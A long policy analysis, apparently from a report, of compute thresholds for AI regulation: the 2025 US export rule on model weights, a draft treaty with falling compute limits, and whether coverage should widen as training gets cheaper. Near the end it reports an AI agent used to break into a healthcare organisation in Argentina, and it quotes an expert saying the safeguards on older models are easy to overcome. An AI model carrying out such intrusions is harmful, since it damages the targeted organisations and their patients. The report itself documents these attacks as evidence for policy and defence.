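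The entry also applied to closed models trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American export rules, regardless of where the weights were being sent, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. It did not restrict access over the internet, so a company could still sell foreign customers the use of a controlled model if it kept the weights at home.

The bureau controlled weights because anyone who obtains them can copy them instantly and can more easily remove a model's safeguards. A single theft could give a terrorist group permanent access. The bureau did not control the weights of models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations because those weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers had similar models. Government experts expected the next generation, trained with 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. The bureau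 called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared.

### Counting the teacher's compute

Entry 4E091 had a detailed rule for distillation, which the state laws on frontier models lack. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations on the unpublished outputs of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 therefore counted as having used at least 2.05 × 10^26.

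Read literally, the rule covered some very small models. Suppose a hobbyist in Ohio had spent $10 on 10^19 operations to train a model from scratch on her own unpublished collection of GPT-4.5's answers. Since GPT-4.5 took more than 10^26 operations to train, her model would have exceeded the threshold, however badly it performed. She would have needed a licence to email it to a friend in India, but not to post it online, because the rule exempted published weights.

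### Open-weight models

The exemption for published weights had no upper limit on training compute. A company with a model trained using 10^27 operations would probably not have got a licence to sell a copy to an Indian bank, but it could have published the same weights for anyone to use. The rule's security guidelines for data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, also state that nothing in them prevents "intentional publication" of weights.

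The bureau generally exempted published information, but it also gave reasons specific to AI. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers had better methods that they kept secret. Open weights also helped small research groups study safety and small companies build products such as translation software. The bureau concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now". Its reasoning depended on open models remaining weaker than closed ones, and the bureau said the government would keep monitoring them.

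People could also fine-tune an open model and export the result without publishing it. The exemption ended if the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the exception's comparison figure, whichever was higher. (The rule's preamble gives 2 × 10^25, apparently by mistake.)

### The exception for weaker closed models

Under the exception as the preamble describes it, closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model" would need no licence. The US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy would determine which open model was the most powerful. The bureau argued that an adversary who can download the best open model has no incentive to steal a worse closed one.

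The same department had made a similar comparison in 2024. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report by its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), recommended assessing closed models that were more capable than advanced open ones, as an indication of what open models might soon be able to do.

The legal text of the exception uses performance to choose a reference model but compares closed models with it by compute. Officials would first identify the most advanced published model, using "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". They would then estimate how many operations the most efficient published methods would need to train an equally capable model. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that would be exempt, and nobody would have to test it.

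Let A be this estimate, and A_max the highest value it has reached. A closed model needed a licence if its counted training compute C satisfied

C ≥ max(10^26, A_max)

The formula uses the highest value because the text specifies that the number of operations "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Without this provision, better methods would have lowered the estimate every year, and companies could have lost an exemption they had relied on.

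The estimate could also differ from the compute the open model's developer used. If a company published the weights of a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations but kept its unusually efficient methods secret, other developers might need 2 × 10^26 operations to match it, and the threshold would then be the higher number.

The exception was only partly automatic. No official had to amend the rule, and there was no congressional waiting period like the 180 days that affected the Power Mac G4. But an exporter had to establish that its model qualified. It could classify the model itself using any published guidance from the bureau or technical opinions from the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Otherwise, it could ask the bureau to classify the model. The legal threshold therefore moved when somebody published a strong enough model, but a cautious company would have waited for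 officials to estimate how far it had moved.

### When a strong open model appears

Suppose the rule had gone into force, and at the end of 2026 a Chinese company published a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations. Suppose also that American officials estimated that the best published methods would need 3 × 10^26 operations to match it. The rule's threshold would then rise from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 operations, with the following results for four American closed models.

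| Closed model | Training compute | Compared with the open model | Licence before the release | Licence after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 × 10^26 | Weaker | Required | Not required |
| B, trained with secret methods | 2.5 × 10^26 | Stronger | Required | Not required |
| C, badly trained | 3.5 × 10^26 | Weaker | Required | Required |
| D | 1.0 × 10^27 | Stronger | Required | Required |

The results for Models A and D match the preamble's intent, but those for Models B and C do not, because compute is an unreliable guide to performance when developers differ in skill. The allowance for fine-tuning an open model also triples, from 2.5 × 10^25 to 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

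By the end of 2026, a clause with a fixed 2024 reference, like SB 1047's, would have covered many more models, including the new Chinese one, while the export rule would have covered fewer than it did before the release. Both changes would have happened because more people had access to the capability.

A year later, algorithmic efficiency has tripled, and matching the Chinese model takes only 10^26 operations. The limit stays at 3 × 10^26, so model A keeps its exemption. But a new closed model trained with 2.9 × 10^26 operations is now as capable as one that would have taken 8.7 × 10^26 a year before. It is well ahead of the Chinese model, and its maker can export it without a licence under this entry. The provision that gave exporters certainty would have exempted stronger closed models every year, as a plain compute threshold does.

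### Efficient open models would not have moved the line

Models from early 2025 show the opposite problem. The open-weight DeepSeek-R1 slightly outscored the closed models Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 with about a hundredth of their compute. By the preamble's description, both closed models should have been exempt. But if R1 is a fair guide to how much compute published methods needed, the estimate A was far below 10^26, so the exception had no effect and both models would still have needed licences.

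An open model could raise the rule's threshold only if matching it took more than 10^26 operations with published methods. As those methods improve, an open model has to be more capable to do this. The rule's coverage would therefore have shrunk when developers released very large open models, but not when they found ways to match closed models with less compute. Open models have mostly caught up through such efficiency gains, so the exception might have applied less often than its drafters expected.

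A direct comparison of benchmark scores would have served the stated purpose better. It would have exempted Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, and model C but not model B in the example. But it would have had the usual drawbacks of a performance test, and a company could have lowered its model's scores to avoid the export controls.

### Who sets the line

The exception covered any published model, whatever its country of origin, so a foreign company could have weakened the American control by publishing a capable model. This is a realistic possibility. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the largest open-weight model in the world, and that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of training it by distillation. If a foreign developer used distillation to copy an American model's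 abilities and published the result, it could have loosened the controls on other American models.

K3's size does not show that it would have moved the threshold, since its predecessor K2 took only about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. The bureau also had a good answer to the general complaint. The foreign release causes the loss of control, and the exception only takes that loss into account and keeps American companies from losing sales.

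That answer works less well for specialised abilities. As with SB 1047's exemption, a model could be weaker overall but more dangerous at one task, which would give an adversary a strong incentive to obtain it. The exception did not account for such cases, so the bureau would have had to rely on its other controls, such as those on military buyers.

A careless release of an open model would have been hard to undo. Developers cannot take back weights they have published, as the NTIA points out, and the threshold raised by the release would have stayed in place too. Every closed model below it would have lost its licence requirement at once, even if the developer had barely tested the open model. Officials could perhaps have corrected a mistaken estimate of the compute needed, since the rule's text ruled out only reductions due to better algorithms. But they could not have recalled weights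 that companies had exported in the meantime.

The rule gave officials no way to prevent such a release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding how openly to release each model based on its demonstrated safety and the risks of its setting. Under a system like that, a model would at least have been tested before its release could widen the exception. Foreign developers could still have ignored the system, and their releases would also have widened the exception.

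### The rescission and the controls of June 2026

Exporters were supposed to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it. The accompanying guidance concerned chips, including Huawei's, and did not address some aspects of the rule, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

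The department told GAO that it had only begun rescinding the rule, which would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was finished. GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet a final action. It also found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The model-weight control therefore remained in the regulations but was not enforced.

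The bureau sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In its regulatory agenda, the government had described a plan to rescind "portions" of the 2025 changes, without specifying whether these included the control on weights.

According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic disabled access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers on 12 June 2026, after the government ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals. The 2025 rule, by contrast, did not restrict online access, and it exempted most foreign employees of American companies from its licence requirement.

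Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the requirement in a letter dated 30 June (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was aligned with American interests. Officials had named the two models individually, and the public explanation for releasing them did not depend on whether anyone could download an equivalent. No later American rule appears to have revived the 2025 exception.

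## A proposed treaty that would tighten its limits as algorithms improve

The 2025 export rule would have released closed models from control as strong open models appeared, whereas a draft treaty from the same year would extend its controls over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at MIRI, proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI much smarter than humans. The treaty would limit training compute and let officials lower the limits as methods improve, so that it covers smaller and smaller training runs. Scher and colleagues accept that this can't go on indefinitely, because ordinary computers would eventually be able to train a dangerous model, so they also want to restrict research that makes training more efficient. They acknowledge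 that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### The limits and how they change

The draft measures clusters of AI chips against the H100, an Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run | 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
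| Keeping AI chips together or networked | Equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

These limits are low. SB 1047's threshold was a hundred times higher than the one above which the treaty would ban training. The treaty would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1 and required the inspectors' approval for Microsoft's Phi-4. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but the 10^23 limit would stop them from making large modifications. At the price in the four-year example, 10^22 operations cost $10,000, so a determined hobbyist could just about afford a training run that needed approval.

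The draft never mentions performance, so it is not a compute-equivalence clause. It says that limiting capability directly would be preferable, but that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. If officials lower the compute limit as training grows more efficient, the effect is much the same as that of a clause with a frozen reference. As with any compute threshold, developers would know in advance whether a training run was legal.

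A technical body would test models trained within the limits to learn how much capability a given amount of compute now produces, and its Director-General would propose changes. In urgent cases the Director-General could immediately change the compute limits, the cluster size or the research rules. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

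Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus protects the limits from pressure to relax them. But the requirement also makes the limits hard to tighten. If either country objected to an emergency cut, the old limit would return after a month, even if training had become much more efficient. The treaty's regular review conferences would be too infrequent to help much. In the three years between conferences, required compute would fall 27-fold at a rate of threefold a year, or 1,000-fold at tenfold a year.

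### Why the limit has to fall

Peter Barnett, who wrote the treaty with three co-authors, argues in *The Closing Window* that a limit on training compute works only if dangerous models need large clusters that inspectors can watch, and if any model trained below the limit is harmless. As algorithms improve, developers become able to train a dangerous model with less compute than the limit allows, so governments have to lower the limit. Eventually a small cluster that nobody monitors is enough, and the lower limit is hard to enforce. Barnett expects this kind of regulation to become infeasible at some point, for example when a single consumer GPU can train a dangerous model.

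One successful violation could defeat the treaty. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, so once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse and sees no reliable way to tell when governments have waited too long. He therefore recommends that they start tracking AI chips now, while most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres.

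### From 10^24 operations to one undeclared cluster

According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s running efficiently would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The largest cluster that the treaty lets people keep undeclared could therefore already reach the banned level, given two years. A single H100 would take 32 years to do so.

If required compute falls by a factor of g each year, then a cluster of n H100s that starts t years after the treaty can train an equally capable model in

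T = 32 / (n × g^t) years

The table shows how many years pass before a training run becomes as short as the time in the first column.

| Length of the training run | 16 H100s, g = 3 | 16 H100s, g = 10 | One H100, g = 3 | One H100, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Three months | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| One month | 2.9 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| One week | 4.2 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 3.2 |

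A group in a hurry would finish soonest by waiting eight or nine months for better methods and then starting, rather than waiting for the one-month run. It would have the model after a total of 1.6 years at the threefold rate or 1.1 years at the tenfold rate.

Officials could respond by lowering the cluster limit. To ensure that an undeclared cluster always needed two years, they would have to cut the limit from 16 H100s to one within 2.5 years at the threefold rate, or 1.2 years at the tenfold rate. If a gaming GPU is a fifth as fast as an H100, the limit would fall to a single gaming GPU after about four years at the threefold rate, or two years at the tenfold rate.

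These figures are for a model at the treaty's limit, which Scher and colleagues consider harmless with 2025 methods. A dangerous model would presumably take more compute. If it took 10^27 operations when the treaty began, the required compute would fall to 10^24 after 6.3 years at the threefold rate or three years at the tenfold rate. After 9.2 or 4.4 years, respectively, an undeclared cluster could train the model in a month. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take at the start.

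The threefold rate probably fits this case better than the tenfold one, which describes catch-up progress, because during a halt nobody would have a dangerous model to catch up with. The compute needed could fall even more slowly, because a ban on large training runs would rule out gains that appear only with large compute budgets, according to Gundlach and colleagues. At the 1.57-fold rate that Patel and Han measured in small runs, the undeclared cluster would need 7.1 years of progress before it could match the 10^24 model in a month, compared with 2.9 years at the threefold rate.

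Researchers limited to small amounts of compute would have more reason to look for methods that work well at that scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises this possibility, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that widely accessible hardware will be enough for superintelligence in the long run. So a ban on large training runs might delay the treaty's failure by years without preventing it.

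### Restrictions on research

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also argues that AI would keep improving under a cap on compute. Limiting researchers' computers would not prevent this either, because researchers could have developed about half of the 36 pretraining improvements in Barnett's catalogue with no more than eight H100s, half the treaty's cluster limit.

The treaty would therefore restrict research on training methods that greatly increase general capabilities or greatly reduce the compute needed, and on methods for spreading training across many small clusters. It would also restrict research on better AI chips, which would make a secret cluster easier to hide. A division of the technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Countries could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on particular applications,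 such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

Research restrictions are also meant to prevent sudden jumps in efficiency. Ho's 2024 study estimated that the Transformer alone reduced required compute 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate. If officials lowered the limit by a factor of three each year, another invention like that would leave it too high.

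Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that making this research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed to a tenth of its former pace, the wait for a one-month run on 16 H100s would grow from 2.9 years to 29 at the threefold rate, and from 1.4 to 14 at the tenfold rate. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the remaining researchers might be among the best and could use AI systems for much of the work. But even a much smaller slowdown would gain more time than repeatedly lowering the cluster limit, which would soon fall to a single chip.

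### The difficulty of verification

Inspectors could find the largest data centres from their buildings and power use. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find, and they allow two years to register every cluster above the limit of 16 chips. Clusters below the limit would be legal, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster big enough for useful research on algorithms.

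He lists 28 ways to check compliance with the research restrictions, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and software that screens a company's code. One of the more promising is to review every training run on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might still invent a better algorithm on a few chips, but using it on a large monitored cluster would reveal it. This protection weakens as training requires less compute, because the group then has less need for a large cluster.

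The restrictions would be easier to enforce while progress depends on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. AI systems that can do the research would remove this advantage, since anyone with enough unmonitored chips could run copies of them. Scher remains uncertain whether countries could verify the restrictions. Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that many of the methods for monitoring chips need years of development.

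Verification also has to be fast enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both keep adding computing capacity during the pause, so the time the weaker country would need to catch up in secret falls from 12 months to 5.7 months after two years. In this example, cooperation remains worthwhile for 18.9 months, or for 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation is never worthwhile. These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, but more efficient algorithms would presumably shorten the time to respond, just as added computing capacity does. The draft treaty could slow the growth in computing capacity because it lets the council limit chip production.

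### The burden on ordinary computing and research

At first, the limits would affect few private individuals. Hardly anyone owns 16 H100s, and a hobbyist would not pass 10^22 operations by accident, since that would take 16 H100s about a week. The burden would grow if officials had to keep lowering the limits. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and say that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway. They present the research restrictions as the way to avoid the need for such monitoring.

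This makes the treaty less intrusive for computer owners but more intrusive for researchers. The proposal calls restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea." It cites the American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as someone produces it, but acknowledges that the courts have never settled whether that law is constitutional. Useful AI research may also be harder to separate from dangerous research than the treaty implies, since a method that makes medical models cheaper to train may do the same for general models. Scher warns that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression, or damage legitimate research through poorly drafted rules.

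### Whether the risk justifies it

The case for accepting these drawbacks rests on the danger of superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. For less convinced readers, Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more.

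The survey shows that the worry is common among experts, but it does not measure the risk. Someone who thinks extinction is far less likely, or doubts that a treaty would prevent it, could reasonably reject the proposal. The halt might last decades and would delay useful as well as dangerous technology. Scher and colleagues accept that delay, and they acknowledge that their paper does not fully defend their view of how hard it is to make superintelligence safe.

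Their argument also applies only to extreme capabilities. *The Closing Window* defines a catastrophically dangerous model as one that could cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to develop another model that could, or do either after modification. Barnett wrote in 2026 that existing models did not meet this definition, so a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 did not meet it either. The treaty would prevent companies from training many harmless models, but only to leave a safety margin. Under its opening limits, a hobbyist who found a legal way to match that 2024 model with fewer than 10^22 operations would not need approval.

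## Whether the widening reach is a defect or the purpose

The draft treaty would deliberately lower its compute limits as training grows more efficient. SB 1047's performance test would have reached smaller models in much the same way, but several critics considered this a flaw. Which view is right depends largely on whether a model with the abilities of a good 2024 model will be as dangerous in 2028 or 2032 as it was in 2024. If society learns to withstand such models, continuing to regulate them would be a burden with little benefit. Otherwise, ceasing to regulate them would remove protection just as more people become able to make them.

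### Eight rules compared

| Rule | Reference | Who decides | Floor | Exemption | Drift | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, spring 2024 | Frozen: a 10^26 model of 2024 | Developer, then courts | None | Models shown to lack hazardous capabilities | Reaches smaller models | Replaced in June 2024 |
| SB 1047 as passed | None | Nobody | 10^26 operations and $100 million | None | Weakest covered model gets stronger | Vetoed |
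| California, New York and Illinois laws | None | Nobody | 10^26 operations | Lighter duties below $500 million of revenue | Weakest covered model gets stronger | Enacted |
| New York's distillation clause | Moving: the teacher model | Developer, then courts | $5 million | Developers below $100 million in total | Frees better distilled models | Dropped in March 2026 |
| EU designation power | Moving, as the Commission reads it: the most advanced models | Commission | None | Reassessment on request | Follows the frontier | In force, with no known use below 10^25 operations |
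| Computer export controls | Fixed speed, until officials raised it | Formula | None | Friendly countries | Reaches ordinary computers | Raised 27-fold from 1996 to 2002 |
| 2025 export rule on weights | Moving: the best open-weight model | Exporter or officials | 10^26 operations | Published weights | Frees larger closed models | Unenforced since May 2025 |
| Draft treaty | Compute limits that officials lower | Technical body and council | 10^22 operations | Existing models | Reaches smaller training runs | Proposal |

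Three of these rules hold a level of performance roughly fixed: the spring text of SB 1047, the computer controls between official increases, and the draft treaty. Their outcomes show that none is a clean test.

The removal of SB 1047's clause is also weak evidence about the clause's merits. Mowshowitz blamed the June amendments on industry lobbying and exaggerated claims. Greenblatt supported the bill too, but had asked for the clause to be removed because he thought a plain threshold would work better.

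### One model from 2028 under each rule

Suppose a small company finishes an open-weight model at the end of 2028. As in the four-year example, training took 1.2 × 10^24 operations and cost about $430,000, and the model performs as well as the 2024 reference model.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, spring 2024 | Covered, but exempt if the company can cite a stronger exempt model |
| SB 1047 as passed | Not covered: it would need 83 times the compute and over 200 times the spending |
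| California, New York and Illinois laws | Not covered: it would need 83 times the compute |
| New York's distillation clause | Not covered even if distilled, because training cost less than $5 million |
| EU designation power | No duty to notify, and extra duties only if the Commission designates the model |
| Computer export controls | A computer in this position would need a licence for some countries until officials raised the threshold |
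| 2025 export rule on weights | No licence, because the company published the weights |
| Draft treaty | Banned, because the run exceeds even the opening limit of 10^24 operations |

The results range from a ban to no duties, and slightly different facts would change some of them. For example, the 2025 export rule would have required a licence if the company had kept the weights private and trained the model mainly on unpublished outputs from a closed 10^26-operation model.

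In the EU, whether the model is covered would depend on the standard of comparison. Training an equally good model with 2023 methods would have taken about 3 × 10^26 operations, so a fixed 2023 standard would easily cover the newer model. The Commission's interpretation would exclude it unless it became very popular.

Under SB 1047's spring text, the company's maximum penalty for a first violation would have been about $43,000, which might be less than the cost of complying.

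### The case for following a capability

Supporters of a compute-equivalence clause saw its widening reach as its purpose, because a cyberattack that destroys a hospital's records does the same harm however little the attacker's model cost to train. Greenblatt's *Thoughts on SB 1047* says the bill was intended to place requirements only on models that could cause massive harm, and that the 2024 reference was included to handle algorithmic improvements. Mowshowitz's *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* includes the same reference in what it calls the bill's core mechanism.

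A raw threshold, by contrast, exempts a capability once developers can reach it with less compute. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge dissertation, Kembery (2024) argues that compute thresholds rest on the assumption that powerful models are few, expensive and easy to see. Using the CNAS rule of thumb that costs fall a thousandfold in five years, Kembery estimates that in 2029 matching the best models of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car, and training a model like Microsoft's small Phi 3 would cost about $83. Kembery acknowledges that progress might plateau first, and under the slower estimates of algorithmic efficiency, costs would take much longer to fall that far. But a 10^26 threshold would never cover either model, however much harm it enabled.

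The best reply is that dangerous capabilities usually appear first in the models of large developers, which a raw threshold does cover. Pilz and colleagues expect this because the biggest spenders stay ahead even as everyone's methods improve. If a large company discovers that its model can help attack a power grid, governments have some time to build defences or pass a new law covering smaller developers before those developers can reproduce the ability. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of large developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

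A reader who responded to Mowshowitz's post on the June amendments reasoned that the first hazardous model might be very expensive, in which case the amended bill would cover it and legislators would probably have years to act before anyone could train an equally capable model for $100 million. The reader thought the bill would be less reliable if the first hazardous model appeared very soon or after a sudden improvement in algorithms, because a developer might then build it for less than $100 million. The reader considered these cases unlikely and expected them to require a rapid government response anyway.

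This reply justifies starting with large developers, but it is a weaker reason to ignore everyone else permanently. The warning is useful only if somebody acts on it, and the fate of SB 1047 shows how hard it can be to pass even one law. Large developers may also miss a danger, because without rigorous tests, as Pilz and colleagues note, some abilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available. Some dangers may also begin in small specialised models. Their example is AlphaFold, which took only about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. They think similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon. A clause based on general performance would miss those tools too, so this is an argument for a separate rule on biological models.

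### The case against it

The first complaint is about the cost to small developers. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warned that rules focused on an absolute level of capability would affect more and more small developers, perhaps eventually individual citizens. They called this "both impractical and undesirable". If security and expert tests cost $500,000 for each model, for example, they would add half a percent to the cost of a $100 million training run but more than double the cost of the $430,000 one. The regulator would also have many more developers to supervise.

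Supporters can answer that a dangerous model is no safer because its developer is short of money, and that a company that can't afford to test whether its model would help somebody make a pathogen has a weak case for publishing it. This answer is convincing when there is good reason to suspect danger. It is much weaker when large developers have already tested similar models and found no danger, because the small company would be paying to confirm what others already know.

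Enforcement is a bigger problem. At the chip speeds assumed in the draft treaty, about 200 rented H100s could train the 2028 model in ten weeks. They would perform about 2 × 10^17 operations per second, one five-hundredth of the 10^20 at which President Biden's executive order required cloud providers to report a cluster. A developer could also split the work between providers. Researchers have built software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use with 95 percent accuracy, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Ansari also found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical check.

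An anonymous developer could therefore train a covered model, upload it and face no consequences, while honest competitors paid for tests. The usual answer is that a law can be worthwhile without catching everyone. So far, the small models that match a 2024 reference have come from identifiable companies and institutes, many of which want to sell services where they might be regulated. But this answer gets weaker as the cost of training falls towards what one person can pay, because a growing share of potential developers will have no business to protect. Bernardi and colleagues also expect some countries to remain more permissive than others.

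Another objection is that a developer's duties would prevent almost no harm if its model is easy to replace, however dangerous the capability was when it first appeared in earlier models. If people can already download twenty models that are equally good at everything relevant, stopping a twenty-first barely inconveniences an attacker.

A supporter could reply that this objection holds only if the clause has already failed. A clause in force since 2024 would have applied to the first of those twenty models. Under SB 1047, as Greenblatt explained, a developer could not in practice have published a model with hazardous capabilities until the world had become robust enough that those capabilities were no longer hazardous. However, this defence works only if the law binds whoever publishes first, and many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Once an equally capable model is available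 from anywhere, there is little point in requiring a small company to guard its weights against theft. Testing the company's model could still be useful, because two models with the same general scores can differ in a dangerous skill.

### How fast a threshold should fall

Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving a compute threshold in both directions. Lowering it as fast as algorithms become more efficient would keep it tied to one level of capability. But the same efficiency gains put that capability within reach of more start-ups and academics, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler's first consideration, however, is how much is known about the models' risks. Regulators cover these models because they might be dangerous, so if experience shows that models at a given level pose little risk, the threshold should rise to exclude them.

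They also argue that the danger posed by a given capability can change. AI might help defenders more than attackers, the number of people who want to misuse it might rise or fall, and society might get better at managing it. They therefore treat efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. A clause with a frozen reference always lowers its threshold at that maximum rate.

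A small extension of the formula for required compute makes the point clearer. Let a be the factor by which the capability that society can safely tolerate grows each year, measured by the compute that 2024 methods would need to produce it. A threshold that keeps the risk constant is then

T(t) = C0 × (a / g)^(t − t0)

With a 10^26 reference from the end of 2024 and g = 3, the threshold at the end of 2028 depends on a as follows.

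| Yearly growth in tolerable capability (a) | Threshold at the end of 2028 (FLOP) | Is the 2028 model above it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.1 × 10^23 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.2 × 10^24 | Just at it |
| 1.5 | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 3 | 1.0 × 10^26 | No |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10^26 | No |

A frozen reference is right if a = 1, meaning that the amount of effective compute society can safely tolerate doesn't grow. A permanent threshold of 10^26 operations is right only if that amount triples every year (a = 3), or grows tenfold every year under Anson Ho's best guess for efficiency gains. Defenders of raw thresholds seldom mention this assumption, which seems at least as strong as assuming no growth.

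Nobody has measured *a*, and it could be less than 1. Heim and Koessler's upper limit applies only if society is no more vulnerable than before, but they accept that attackers could become more numerous or more willing to use AI. In that case, a threshold might have to fall faster than training becomes more efficient.

They advised reviewing thresholds at least every couple of months. They criticised the EU's AI Act for directing the Commission to consider better algorithms and hardware but not new knowledge about risk or changes in society. Cheaper hardware does not change what a given amount of compute can produce, so regulators who raise a threshold because hardware has become cheaper may reduce the burden on developers, but they accept more risk.

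### Whether society adapts to a fixed capability

Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for changes that reduce the harm from a capability without altering which models exist or who has them. They divide these changes by the stage at which they work. For example, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secrets. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, so the criminal is less likely to try (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails, so the attempt fails (defence). It can also keep false documents among the real ones, so a successful theft does less damage (remedy).

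One can write the expected harm in a year as

harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Adaptation therefore has to counteract the access effect. As a capability becomes cheaper, more people can use it, and attempts rise. If attempts double each year while defence and remedy together cut the product of the other two factors by 30 percent a year, annual harm still grows by 40 percent a year and almost quadruples in four years. To keep harm constant in this example, society would have to halve that product every year.

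Bernardi and colleagues cite the eventual fall in pedestrian collisions and smoking in the United Kingdom as examples of successful adaptation. Pedestrian deaths fell partly because of deliberate efforts, including speed limits and safety campaigns. Society may adapt to AI in the same way, but the access effect leaves much less time to do so.

### Cheap open models in the autumn of 2026

The best recent evidence comes from cybersecurity. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). The attackers combined software built to test an organisation's defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Supporters of a frozen reference worry about this situation, in which low cost and easy access make an existing capability more harmful.

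Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, described by Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which is tracking dozens of groups that let AI agents make decisions. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's system handled database commands. Loui said attackers could turn easily available models, such as those from DeepSeek, into powerful hacking tools, and the safeguards on these older models were easy to overcome.

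But the NCSC also found that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. None of the weaknesses were new, and most organisations could still fix them. The attacks were also noisy and so easier to detect, though the agency warned that future tools may be stealthier (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

These findings are consistent because fixes had been available, in many cases for years, but organisations had not applied them. Before AI, a forgotten key or an unprotected connection might have gone unnoticed for a long time. A cheap agent that runs continuously can find it in minutes. In the formula above, AI raised the number of attempts, while the chance of success stayed high because defenders were slow. The report is therefore good evidence both that society can adapt to this level of capability and that it had not yet done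 so.

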